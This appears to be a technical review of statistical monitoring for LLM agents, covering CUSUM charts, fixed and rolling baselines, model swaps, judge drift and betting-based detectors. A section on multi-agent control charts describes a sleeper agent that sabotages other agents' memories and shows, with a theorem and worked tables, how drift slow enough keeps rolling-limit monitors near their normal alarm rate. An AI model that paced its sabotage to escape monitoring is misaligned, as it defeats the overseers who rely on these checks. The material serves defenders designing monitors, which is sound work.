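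CUSUM theory predicts this pattern. Suppose a fault shifts one channel by one standard deviation, and two charts each give a false alarm about every 938 steps. One is a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 that starts from zero, and the other tests each step separately. Their chances of raising an alarm before the run ends are roughly as follows.

| Steps left | CUSUM | Each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 6% |
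| 9 | 50% | 16% |
| 20 | over 90% | 32% |

With three steps left, the CUSUM has too little time to accumulate evidence, so even a perfectly tuned one would miss nearly every shift of this size. Dubey's monitor did better than this on short runs because most of the injected faults were large.

Many real runs end soon after a fault, which leaves the monitor little time to detect it. Dubey also tested the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a public set of agent runs that includes 771 failures. Of these, 61 percent ended within three steps of the fault, and only 7 percent had nine or more steps left. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it detected 4.8 percent of the failures. Among failures with at least nine steps left, it detected 51 percent, compared with 17 percent for the distance. An operator whose agents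 finish in six or seven steps has little reason to run a CUSUM inside each run.

### Another model behind the same agent

Dubey calibrated the monitor on agents that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to agents that used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama runs were not inherently hard to monitor.

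A small mismatch is enough to cause this, because CUSUM accumulates it. If the new model's ordinary style raises the average z from 0 to 1.5, with κ = 0.5 the total grows by an average of one unit per step and passes a threshold of 6 in about seven steps, even in a run with no fault. Healthy and faulty runs both end far above the threshold, so they are hard to tell apart.

Other monitors have transferred better to new models. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each run to its sequence of actions and mapped which actions follow which. They then trained classifiers to predict failure from a run's path through the map. On customer-service tasks, the classifiers had a mean AUROC of 0.877 on the model that supplied their training data and 0.786 on other models. Action sequences may be a baseline that transfers better between models, because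 the order of actions depends largely on the tools and tasks, whereas wording and timing depend more on the model. The classifiers were also trained on labelled failures, unlike Dubey's monitor.

An average can hide poor results for individual models, however. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied a predictor of success and failure to coding agents whose models it had not been trained on. Calibration errors usually differed little between unseen models. But the predictor's confidence was persistently about 14 percentage points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. An operator would have to test a new model to know whether it was one of the exceptions.

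A 75 percent false-alarm rate makes a monitor useless for detecting failures, but it clearly shows that the agent no longer matches its validated profile, because the model did change. Suppose 5 percent of runs normally set off an alarm and the share jumps to 75 percent. A CUSUM across runs would add ln(0.75/0.05), or 2.7, for each run with an alarm and subtract 1.3 for each run without one. With a threshold of ln(1,000), it would detect the change in about four runs. It wouldn't show whether the new model was better or worse. A minor update would also shift the share much less than a switch between model families.

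### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey also ran 30 tasks without injecting anything, at a high temperature to encourage mistakes. Eleven runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it blended in unsourced material. The monitor, with its existing calibration, caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on this set was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rank successful runs as more suspicious than failed ones. The early stops may explain this, since they gave the totals less time to grow. Even with a baseline built from healthy runs at the same temperature, the monitor raised false alarms on 36 percent of healthy runs.

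Eleven failures are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a larger study suggests that the early stops are typical. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each run to look for a step after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 11 percent of the failures. In the others, the agent gave up or handed over the task while it could still have succeeded. CUSUM detects lasting changes, and a run that goes normally until it stops doesn't contain one.

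Naagarajan and Streif's own detector, like Dubey's, learns only from successful runs. It scores a run by its most unusual step. Its AUROC was 0.787 when it measured the model's internal activations but 0.551 when it measured the text, which was worse than counting the steps (0.716). Transcript length was a good sign of failure for the airline agents, which worked longer before giving up, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A one-sided chart that signals only on longer transcripts would have suited the airline runs but missed most of the retail failures.

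The text measure also depended on who was talking to the agent. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer. Real customers change too, which is a reason for caution about any chart based on wording. Measuring activations avoided the problem, but most operators of hosted models cannot access them.

Even the better signal produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. With a threshold that flags 10 percent of good runs, a quarter of the alerts point to real failures if 5 percent of runs fail, and only 6 percent do if 1 percent fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

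Detectors trained on labelled failures do somewhat better. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on counts of repeated actions, loops and errors in runs by web agents. Most of the runs used newer models than Dubey's, such as GPT-5.2. At a threshold that wrongly stopped 5 percent of successful runs, the classifier caught 23 percent of failing runs on each of two benchmarks. At a threshold that wrongly stopped 20 percent, it caught 43 to 45 percent. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network trained on the final outcomes of past runs. With a nominal false alarm rate of 10 percent, it flagged 56 to 93 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Standard log anomaly detectors gave alerts only just before the end of the run. An operator looking for a kind of drift that has never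 occurred has no labelled examples of it, so these results are probably a rough upper limit on what a CUSUM on similar telemetry could do.

Higher scores in this field tend to come from easier labels. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, report that a detector trained on normal runs was 96 percent accurate on one system and 90 percent on another. But their rules labelled a run as abnormal if the agent used any tool more than once, and the number of tool calls was one of the detector's inputs. The anomalies it missed were mostly short runs in which the agent took the wrong path without looping or causing an error. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which also needs no labelled failures, has an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94, but on synthetic benchmarks.

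### Checks that need no baseline

Some failures can be detected without statistics. Dubey wrote a check that recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received, and compared this check with the monitor on the same runs.

| | Check | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, normal temperature | 60% | 54% |
| False alarms, normal temperature | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |
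| Failures caught, high temperature | 65% | 40% |
| False alarms, high temperature | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 |

A second check, which confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires, raised the share of failures caught to 96 percent at both temperatures. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in the normal-temperature runs, so those runs are not a fair test. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 54 percent of failures without the second check and 93 percent with it, and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs. Because the arithmetic doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, the checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, catching all 110 failures and raising no false alarms in ten correct runs.

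An agent can also use a failed check to correct its work. Dubey returned each failed run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. The agent recovered in 45 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent when it simply tried again. Overall task success rose from 52 to 73 percent.

Such checks work only if somebody knows in advance what a correct run must contain, which is feasible for an expense report but much harder for a market analysis. A statistical alarm is still useful for failures that nobody thought to check for. The two methods combine well, because a reliable check gives each run a pass-or-fail score, and a CUSUM chart of those scores shows whether runs have begun to fail more often.

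### Drift from one run to the next

Dubey's totals start from zero in every run, which is right for catching a fault within a run but discards evidence of slower changes. Even within a run, every monitor based on surprise at each step missed a change of goal that was slow enough, probably because the predictions adapt to the drift, as other learned baselines can.

The same problem is larger across weeks of runs. The first of the three Claude Code faults, the reduced reasoning, began on 4 March 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic began investigating complaints early that month but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

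A chart for this kind of drift would take one observation per run. An operator could build it in these steps:

1. Reduce each run to a few summaries, such as the number of steps, the share of tool calls that fail, the length of the answer, the result of any checks and the highest total that a within-run monitor reached.
2. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of each summary from the approval runs, separately for each type of task.
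3. Standardise each new run's summaries and run a two-sided CUSUM on each one, without resetting between runs.
4. Set the threshold by block resampling of the approval runs.

Five summaries require ten one-sided charts. If the runs were independent, the usual settings for ten channels (k = 0.5 and h = 7.3) would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 15 runs, within a working day at 50 runs a day. To detect smaller shifts, the operator could also run a slower chart. A single one-sided chart with k = 0.1 and an ARL of 938 runs would detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in about 110 runs, or a little over two days.

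Charts like these should be separate for each model and product version where there is enough traffic, since a partial rollout is hard to see in an overall average. The operator also has to record changes to the logging, because missing log entries look the same on a chart as missing thinking. For example, a user's analysis of stored transcripts suggested that Claude Code was thinking much less. A member of the Claude Code team, bcherny, replied that a display setting had removed the thinking from the transcripts while the thinking itself continued. In the same reply, bcherny acknowledged two real changes in February that could have affected the thinking itself.

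Some shifts between runs are short-lived. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed agents with memory through changes in their environment, over 7,040 tasks. The average number of rounds of tool use rose from 10.7 to 12.7 on the first affected task and fell back to 11.2 by the fourth. If the standard deviation were four rounds, the initial rise would be half a standard deviation, and a CUSUM would accumulate little before most of the rise had gone. Missing this shift would probably do no harm, because the agents were adapting.

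### A steady rate with changed reasons

No chart can detect a change that doesn't alter the distribution of its statistic. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give the example of an agent that approves 73 percent of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons. Suppose the agent used to judge applicants by income, and approved 90 percent of those with a steady job and 56 percent of those without. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is 73 percent. The agent then starts to judge applications by how well they are written, and approves 73 percent of each group. The overall rate has the same distribution as before, so the KL divergence is zero and the chart will raise only false alarms, whatever its threshold. Separate charts for the two groups would detect the change within a few dozen applications each, but only if the operator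 had thought to divide applicants by employment.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning. A language model converts each chain of reasoning into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Their method compares the average vector of the last 100 runs with the average of 500 approved runs. The drift score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages.

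The threshold has to reflect both sample sizes. The random variation in the score is roughly proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. The common shortcut of splitting the 500 approved runs in half and comparing the halves gives 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, which makes the threshold too low. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this flagged about 90 percent of healthy agents in the highest risk tier. Drawing artificial samples of 500 and 100 instead solved the problem, and the monitor then separated all the drifted agents from the healthy ones. The simulation supports the calibration method but provides little evidence about real reasoning, because the vectors were artificial and the drift was large. An agent's reasons could also change while its explanations stay the same because, as Narayanan and Nagaraj caution, what a model writes is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

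Less subtle choices can also hide a change. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that monitors that record only the names of the tools cannot distinguish useful repetition from a pointless loop. A coding agent that edits a file and runs the tests ten times may be making progress or getting nowhere, but the sequence of tool names is the same. The success rate can mislead too. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that a benchmark had counted as successful and found that 21 had broken one of five rules about how the agent should use its tools. If that share doubled, the success rate would not change.

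## Agents whose normal behaviour changes

An agent that learns should change its behaviour after testers approve it. If it remembers where the sales figures are, it will make fewer tool calls next month, and a chart that uses the validated profile as its baseline will eventually raise an alarm because of this improvement. A rolling baseline, such as the smartwatch detector's 28-day window, avoids these alarms because the monitor keeps re-estimating it from recent data. But the baseline also adjusts to harmful changes if they happen slowly enough, so the monitor misses them. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both effects in a group of agents that learn from one another.

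### From answers to a trajectory

The method uses only the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions. Its first three steps come from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025).

1. Every agent answers the same questions at each time step. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar lists.
2. The monitor computes a distance between any two agents, or between one agent and itself at another time. It squares the differences between their lists, adds them up over all the questions, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions.
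3. A technique called multidimensional scaling turns these distances into positions, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between cities. Each agent at each time becomes a point.
4. The monitor measures how much the whole group of points at one time differs from the group at every other time. It then uses the same kind of technique to place each time step on a line.

This leaves one number per time step, and the series of these numbers is the system's trajectory. A large change in the number means that the group has begun to answer differently, and the new answers may be better or worse.

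Helm and colleagues plotted the trajectory on a Shewhart chart rather than a CUSUM chart, with limits set from a reference window. CUSUM has the same baseline problem because it also starts by subtracting a mean. If that mean shifts with the drift, the differences stay small, whether the chart tests each one separately, as a Shewhart chart does, or adds them up, as CUSUM does.

### Fixed and rolling limits

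The main experiment had five agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with the answers to a fifth of the questions and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced a stored answer soon got only about 20 percent of the changing questions right. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, so this system had to keep changing to stay accurate.

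The chart kept raising alarms at this legitimate learning when its limits were calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then held fixed. When the limits were instead recalculated from the previous 200 steps, the trajectory stayed mostly inside them.

Helm and colleagues then made one of the five agents a sleeper agent, which behaved normally until step 400 and then began answering questions with a meaningless set phrase. The other agents could store the phrase and pass it on. In the fast version, the share of sabotaged answers rose to 75 percent within ten steps, and the rolling chart raised several alarms in a row. In the slow version, the share took 800 steps to reach the same level, and the trajectory stayed largely within the limits. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

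These are single runs, so the team simulated each case 100 times to estimate how often the chart raises alarms. The fast attack now took 100 steps. Running a language model that often would have cost too much, so the team replaced it with a simple function that looked up the stored answer and, when it found the sabotage phrase there, repeated it 80 percent of the time. The slow attack again caused fewer alarms than the fast one, and with limits at five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

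The same kind of function allowed much larger simulations. In one, 100 sleeper agents in a system of 100,000, with about 1,000 contacts per agent, planted the phrase in the memory of 57 percent of the others. The chart gave no more alarms than in runs without sabotage, though it gave very few in either case. Slow sabotage was more visible in systems of 1,000 agents or more with only 50 questions, where a single sleeper agent reached every other agent but alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent.

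None of this shows how a live monitor would perform, because Helm and colleagues fitted the trajectory to all the time steps together. The position of step 500 therefore depends partly on what happened at step 900. A live monitor would have to fix its coordinates from a reference period, and a sleeper agent already active in that period could distort them.

### The theorem and the conjecture

Helm and colleagues also prove that slow sabotage can evade a Shewhart chart with rolling limits, under these conditions:

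- Without sabotage, the charted values are i.i.d., and extreme values are very rare.
- The expected displacement of the trajectory is proportional to the expected number of sabotaged answers, up to some maximum, however slowly they arrive.
- The effect on any single step shrinks as sabotage becomes rarer.
- There are enough sleeper agents to make the total displacement predictable.

For any displacement below a certain ceiling, some schedule of sabotage will then very probably achieve it while keeping the chance of an alarm at each step as close as desired to the ordinary false alarm rate. The proof works by spreading a fixed number of sabotaged answers over more and more windows. A thousand answers, for example, is 100 per window over ten windows and ten per window over a hundred. The total effect stays the same while the change within each window shrinks towards zero.

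The second condition looks the most doubtful. Agents that replace old answers may also discard sabotaged ones, so the damage would fade and a slow attack would achieve less. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the i.i.d. condition fails in their own simulation, but they say the result extends to some kinds of dependent data.

They also conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off, so none can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They have not proved this, but it is plausible for a monitor that has only the trajectory, because learning and sabotage could change the trajectory in the same way. A monitor with other information, such as the right answers to some of the questions, may be able to distinguish them.

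### CUSUM with a rolling mean

Suppose an agent's score rises by 0.004 standard deviations per step, and a CUSUM subtracts the mean of the previous 200 steps. Those steps are 100.5 steps old on average, so the mean lags behind the score by 0.004 × 100.5, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the average increment is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the total has no upward trend, even though the score rises by four standard deviations over 1,000 steps.

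For a window of w steps, the lag is the drift per step times (w + 1)/2. The lag stays below the allowance, k, if the drift is slower than 2k/(w + 1) per step, which is about 0.005 here. A window of 1,000 steps would lag by 2 standard deviations and reveal the drift quickly, but it would also cause alarms when an agent legitimately learns at the same speed.

Even with a negative average increment, noise can still carry the total over the threshold. For a one-sided chart with h = 5, Siegmund's approximation gives an alarm about every 60 steps at a lag of 0.4, compared with every 938 steps without drift. This fits the values that JMP, a statistics program, gives for a two-sided chart with the same settings: 139 observations for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations and 38 for a shift of 0.5. Slower drifts are better hidden:

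| Drift per step, in standard deviations | Lag | Steps between alarms | Steps to move by 4 standard deviations | Alarms in that time | Alarms in that time without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.40 | 60 | 1,000 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.20 | 198 | 2,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 415 | 4,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 619 | 8,000 | 13 | 9 |

The figures assume independent, normally distributed observations and ignore the sampling error of the rolling mean. In the first row, 17 alarms instead of one should worry an operator who counts them. But an operator who investigates each alarm separately, by comparing the latest runs with the previous 200, will find a difference of only 0.4 standard deviations each time and may dismiss it. In the last row, the alarm rate is only one and a half times the normal rate.

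With a fixed baseline, the same chart would detect the drift of 0.004 after about 100 steps, when behaviour had moved by about 0.4 standard deviations. Operators can calculate more exact figures for steady drift with *xDcusum.arl*, a function for the statistical language R.

### Slow changes on a smartwatch

Pregnancy causes a slow change of this kind. Adaimi, Thigpen and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Trajectories in Sleep, Temperature Trends, Cardiorespiratory, and Activity Metrics*, analysed data from 10,318 pregnant women who wore a ring made by the researchers' employer, Oura. In pregnancies that went to term, heart rate during sleep rose steadily and peaked in week 32 at about ten beats per minute above its earlier level. This rise is larger than the seven beats per minute typical of a COVID-19 infection, but it averages only 0.045 beats per minute a day. A 28-day rolling mean would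 lag behind it by 14.5 days, or about 0.65 beats per minute.

In *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020) found that one person's daily resting heart rate has a standard deviation of about three beats per minute. The lag is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations, well below the usual allowance.

Alavi and colleagues describe two other kinds of baseline in the Stanford alerting system. NightSignal used the median of all nights so far, and RHRAD used the first month of data. If a woman started wearing the watch on the first day of her pregnancy, by week 32 the NightSignal baseline would be about 5 beats per minute too low and the RHRAD baseline about 9. NightSignal's red alerts require a rise of about 4 beats per minute, so they would become common around week 26.

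The rolling window works better here because the rise is normal. It also works better for seasonal changes. Quer and colleagues found that resting heart rate is about two beats per minute higher in early January than in late July. A baseline fixed in July would be about 0.66 standard deviations too low in January, which would set off a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 in about three weeks. But an illness that raised heart rate as slowly as pregnancy does would be just as hard to detect with the rolling window.

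### Projected drift

To choose a window, an operator needs to know how fast agents drift. *Agent Drift* estimates this from a simulation of 847 workflows rather than from deployed agents. Its author, Abhishek Rath, used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as a fixed baseline and combined 12 measures of behaviour into a stability index. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Projected task success was 87.3 percent in stable systems and 50.6 percent in those that had drifted.

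These numbers reflect the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing k or the window length. The comparison is also partly circular. Drifted systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable ones, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures that define drift. A baseline of 20 interactions is short too. Even if the interactions were independent, the standard error of its mean would be 0.22 standard deviations.

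### A second, fixed reference

An operator can run two charts. One uses a rolling baseline to detect sudden faults. The other compares the agent with its validated profile and uses a larger allowance to tolerate some change from learning.

Suppose the operator accepts a movement of one standard deviation from the profile but wants a review at two. Setting k to the midpoint gives k = 1.5. With h = 5, an agent that has moved by one standard deviation would trigger an alarm about every 938 observations, and one that has moved by two would trigger an alarm after about ten. In the example with a drift of 0.004 per step, the alarm would come around step 350, when the agent has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

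This does not remove the trade-off, because harm that stays within the first standard deviation would probably go undetected, and an agent that learns a great deal would need a review even if everything it learned was useful. But the operator decides how far the agent's behaviour can change before someone reviews it.

Helm and colleagues suggest running a rolling Shewhart chart and a rolling CUSUM together, since sabotage that evades one might not evade the other. This seems weaker than adding a fixed reference, because both rolling baselines would adjust to a slow enough drift.

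### New baselines after approved changes

When the validated profile becomes outdated, the operator can safely replace it only after a review has found the changes in the agent acceptable. The new profile should come from fresh tests, not from live data. If the agent has a memory, testers should give the approval tasks to a copy with its current memory, since the memory is part of what has changed.

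Performance can decline over many updates even when each one is reviewed. If each new version is allowed to be up to two percentage points worse than the last, ten updates can lower performance by 20 points. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for medical AI. An update had to be better on sensitivity or specificity and at most five points worse on the other. The policies compared updates with different earlier versions. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of the simulation.

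| Comparison required for approval | Proposed versions slowly worsened | Proposed versions improved, then alternately worsened and improved |
|---|---|---|
| With the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| With the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| With every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version allowed a steady decline. Comparing it only with the original version prevented that, but in the other simulation this allowed updates that were worse than the version in use, as long as they were acceptable compared with the original. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations. An operator should therefore keep the profile of each approved version of an agent, along with the tasks used to produce that profile.

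These results assume that the patients stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error control in such policies holds only for i.i.d. data. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues in which the better version kept changing, the policy of comparing with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, while the original version had 77.3 percent. Giving every version of an agent the same tasks avoids part of this problem, though old tasks may stop resembling current work.

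### Outcomes that should stay the same

Some measurements should stay the same however much an agent learns. For example, the totals in its expense reports should still match the receipts, and it should still not take forbidden actions. A fixed baseline suits these measurements because legitimate learning should not make them worse.

An operator can also ask questions unrelated to the expected change to measure background drift, then look for changes that exceed it. Bridgeford and Helm tested 99 agents that each played a member of the US Congress and drew on that member's tweets up to a given date. They asked the agents about public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate. Changes in the public health answers were larger near the COVID-19 pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.01 for candy and chocolate. However, the answers about candy also changed, and the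 test gave somewhat too many false positives.

In the experiment by Helm and colleagues, the agents' accuracy on the 40 questions with permanent answers was a suitable measurement to monitor. Learning should only raise this accuracy, while a sleeper agent that answers every kind of question with the same phrase should lower it. A CUSUM of the accuracy with a fixed baseline would probably have detected the slow attack, although the team did not try this. It would not have detected sabotage confined to the ten changing questions.

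## Detectors with weaker assumptions

The usual remedies for correlated data and estimated baselines need either a model of the agent's normal behaviour or a long record of it. Some newer detectors need only a claim, such as "this agent fails at most 5 percent of the time". Their false-alarm guarantee holds for every process that satisfies the claim, whether or not its observations are independent.

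### Betting against a claim

An e-process can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a claim at every observation, on terms that give no expected profit if the claim is true. The wealth is never negative, and if the claim is true, its expected value is at most $1 whenever the gambler chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $100 is then at most 1 percent. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every observation without causing extra false alarms.

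After months of normal behaviour, however, this gambler will have almost nothing left to bet with. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation. Their CUSUM version tracks the most successful of these bets:

M(t) = L(t) × max(M(t−1), 1), with M(0) = 0

Here L(t) is the factor by which observation t multiplies the stake. While the claim holds, the expected value of L(t), given everything that happened before observation t, must be at most 1. The logarithm of M follows Page's recursion, except that the reset comes before each new observation instead of after it. If L(t) is a likelihood ratio, this is the ordinary CUSUM.

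Raising an alarm when M reaches 1/a guarantees an ARL of at least 1/a, even if the observations aren't independent. The gambler has staked $1 per observation, so while the claim holds, the expected wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of observations until then. That wealth is at least 1/a, so the average wait must be at least 1/a observations.

### An agent that should fail at most 5 percent of the time

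Suppose an operator claims that the chance of an agent's next decision failing, given everything so far, never exceeds 5 percent. A suitable bet is

L = 1 + b(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and b is the size of the bet. If the true chance is 5 percent or less, L averages at most 1.

If the failure rate rises to 10 percent, the best b is about 1.05. A failure then doubles M, and a success lowers it by about 5 percent. The logarithm of M grows on average by

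0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207

per decision, so M reaches an alarm level of 10,000 after roughly ln(10,000)/0.0207, or 446 decisions. At 50 decisions a day, that is about nine days, with at least 200 days between false alarms on average.

The guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. If the decisions were independent, an ordinary CUSUM tuned to an ARL of 10,000 would detect the same change in about 200 decisions. The e-detector takes longer because its threshold also has to work for processes that don't meet this assumption. With independent decisions and a 5 percent failure rate, the e-detector's actual ARL would be over half a million.

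Shin and colleagues acknowledge that 1/a can be very conservative for the CUSUM version. They recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version, which adds up all the bets:

M(t) = L(t) × (M(t−1) + 1)

The Shiryaev–Roberts version has the same threshold and guarantee as the CUSUM version, and never raises its alarm later. In the example it would take roughly 250 decisions. On eight seasons of point differences from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm in March 2015 and the CUSUM version in February 2016.

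The operator also has to choose b without knowing the new failure rate. The bet designed for a 10 percent failure rate tends to lose money at 7 percent. But the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the operator can run one for each candidate rate and split the stake between them. An equal split between two e-detectors delays detection of the 10 percent rate by at most about 34 decisions.

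### What the claim has to cover

The 5 percent limit must hold for every decision given its history, which is stricter than limiting the average. Suppose an agent fails 3 percent of the time after a success but 20 percent of the time after a failure, because the mistake stays in its memory. Its overall failure rate is only 3.6 percent, but the 20 percent rate after a failure breaks the limit. Raising the limit to 20 percent would restore the guarantee but make the detector nearly useless.

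A better solution is to bet once a day on the share of decisions that failed, since x can be any number from 0 to 1. With 50 decisions a day, the expected share is about 4 percent even if the previous day ended with a failure, so the 5 percent claim holds.

The approval tests also have to support the limit. If an agent fails 2 of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 6 percent.

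Finally, the operator must be able to observe failures. Many operators leave the scoring to another language model, called a judge, which can drift too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Since the examples and their labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the product's scores. If both raise an alarm within a set period, the method attributes the drift to the judge.

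Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. The method detected a switch to another version of the model in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt made the product look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The common alternative of repeating a standard significance test on a rolling window gave false alarms on 75 percent of streams without drift. Unless the human-labelled examples are rescored often, the product's alarm may come long before the judge's and lead the operator to fix the product instead of the judge.

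### Learning what to bet on

A failure rate is easy to bet on, but a stream of text can change in countless ways. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the detector work out what to bet on as the data arrive. At each step it does the following:

1. It estimates when a change might have happened in the data so far.
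2. It trains a classifier to tell the observations before that moment from those after it.
3. It scores the next observation with this classifier and subtracts the average score of a calibration set of 30 normal observations.
4. It multiplies the stake by 1 plus half the difference, using the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion.

Because the detector chooses each bet before it sees the next observation, it can change its mind as often as it likes.

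One version of the detector represents each text or image as a list of numbers (an embedding). Another uses a language model to extract key phrases and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most. It then turns those topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averages the two detectors.

| Data | Change | Fastest learning detectors |
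|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| AI-drafted clinical notes, with doctors' edits | The supplier updates the model | Ensemble and embeddings |

The learning detectors were generally faster than detectors with a fixed score, such as the distance from a typical normal observation or the similarity to a written description of the change. On the reviews, even a fixed detector with a description of the true change was slow, which suggests that an operator who guesses the right kind of drift may still describe it poorly. The question-based detector was only slightly slower than one that used the true difference between the two sets of reviews.

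The most realistic test used clinical notes from a rheumatology department and a real update whose details the supplier had not disclosed. Embeddings probably did better here because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts, but the questions were more useful for explaining the change. In one run, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content fell from 91 to 68 percent. The doctors also reported that the drafts had improved, so the change was real but needed no repair.

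False alarms were about as rare as intended, or rarer, on review and bird streams without a change. Zhou and colleagues ran this check only on the detectors without a language model, but argue that false alarms are controlled in the same way for the question-based detector. In simulations, a calibration set of 30 was large enough, and a set of 10 was too small only when the target ARL was 10,000.

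These results are averages over many calibration sets, so they can hide the effect of a bad one, as with any estimated baseline. Suppose the detector bets on mentions of atmosphere, and the true share of reviews with one is 52 percent, but only 13 of the 30 calibration reviews have one. About one calibration set in five would have 13 or fewer. With a baseline this low, the stake would tend to grow even without any change, and could pass an alarm level of 300 within a few hundred reviews. A detector that keeps changing what it bets on is less exposed to this error.

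The formal guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, and it assumes independent observations. The method removes the need to know what will change, but it brings back the independence assumption that the 5 percent example avoided.

### Conformal test martingales

Other detectors need neither a limit nor a calibration set. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a conformal test martingale to decide when a model needs retraining. This method gives each observation a score, such as the model's prediction error, and expresses the score's rank among all scores so far as a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so p is uniform and independent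 of its earlier values.

The detector bets against this uniformity by multiplying its wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 by 0.6, so a run of low ranks makes the wealth grow. The CUSUM version divides the current wealth by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. This threshold is also a lower bound on the ARL.

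The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the observations is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable. If an agent fails ten of its first 100 tasks, ten failures in a row must be as likely as any other specific arrangement. Trends, weekly cycles, clustered failures and learning by the agent all violate this assumption. Xie adds that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops, so exchangeability is hard to justify for a deployed language model. Results from fixed test prompts, sent in random order and in fresh sessions, come much closer to being exchangeable.

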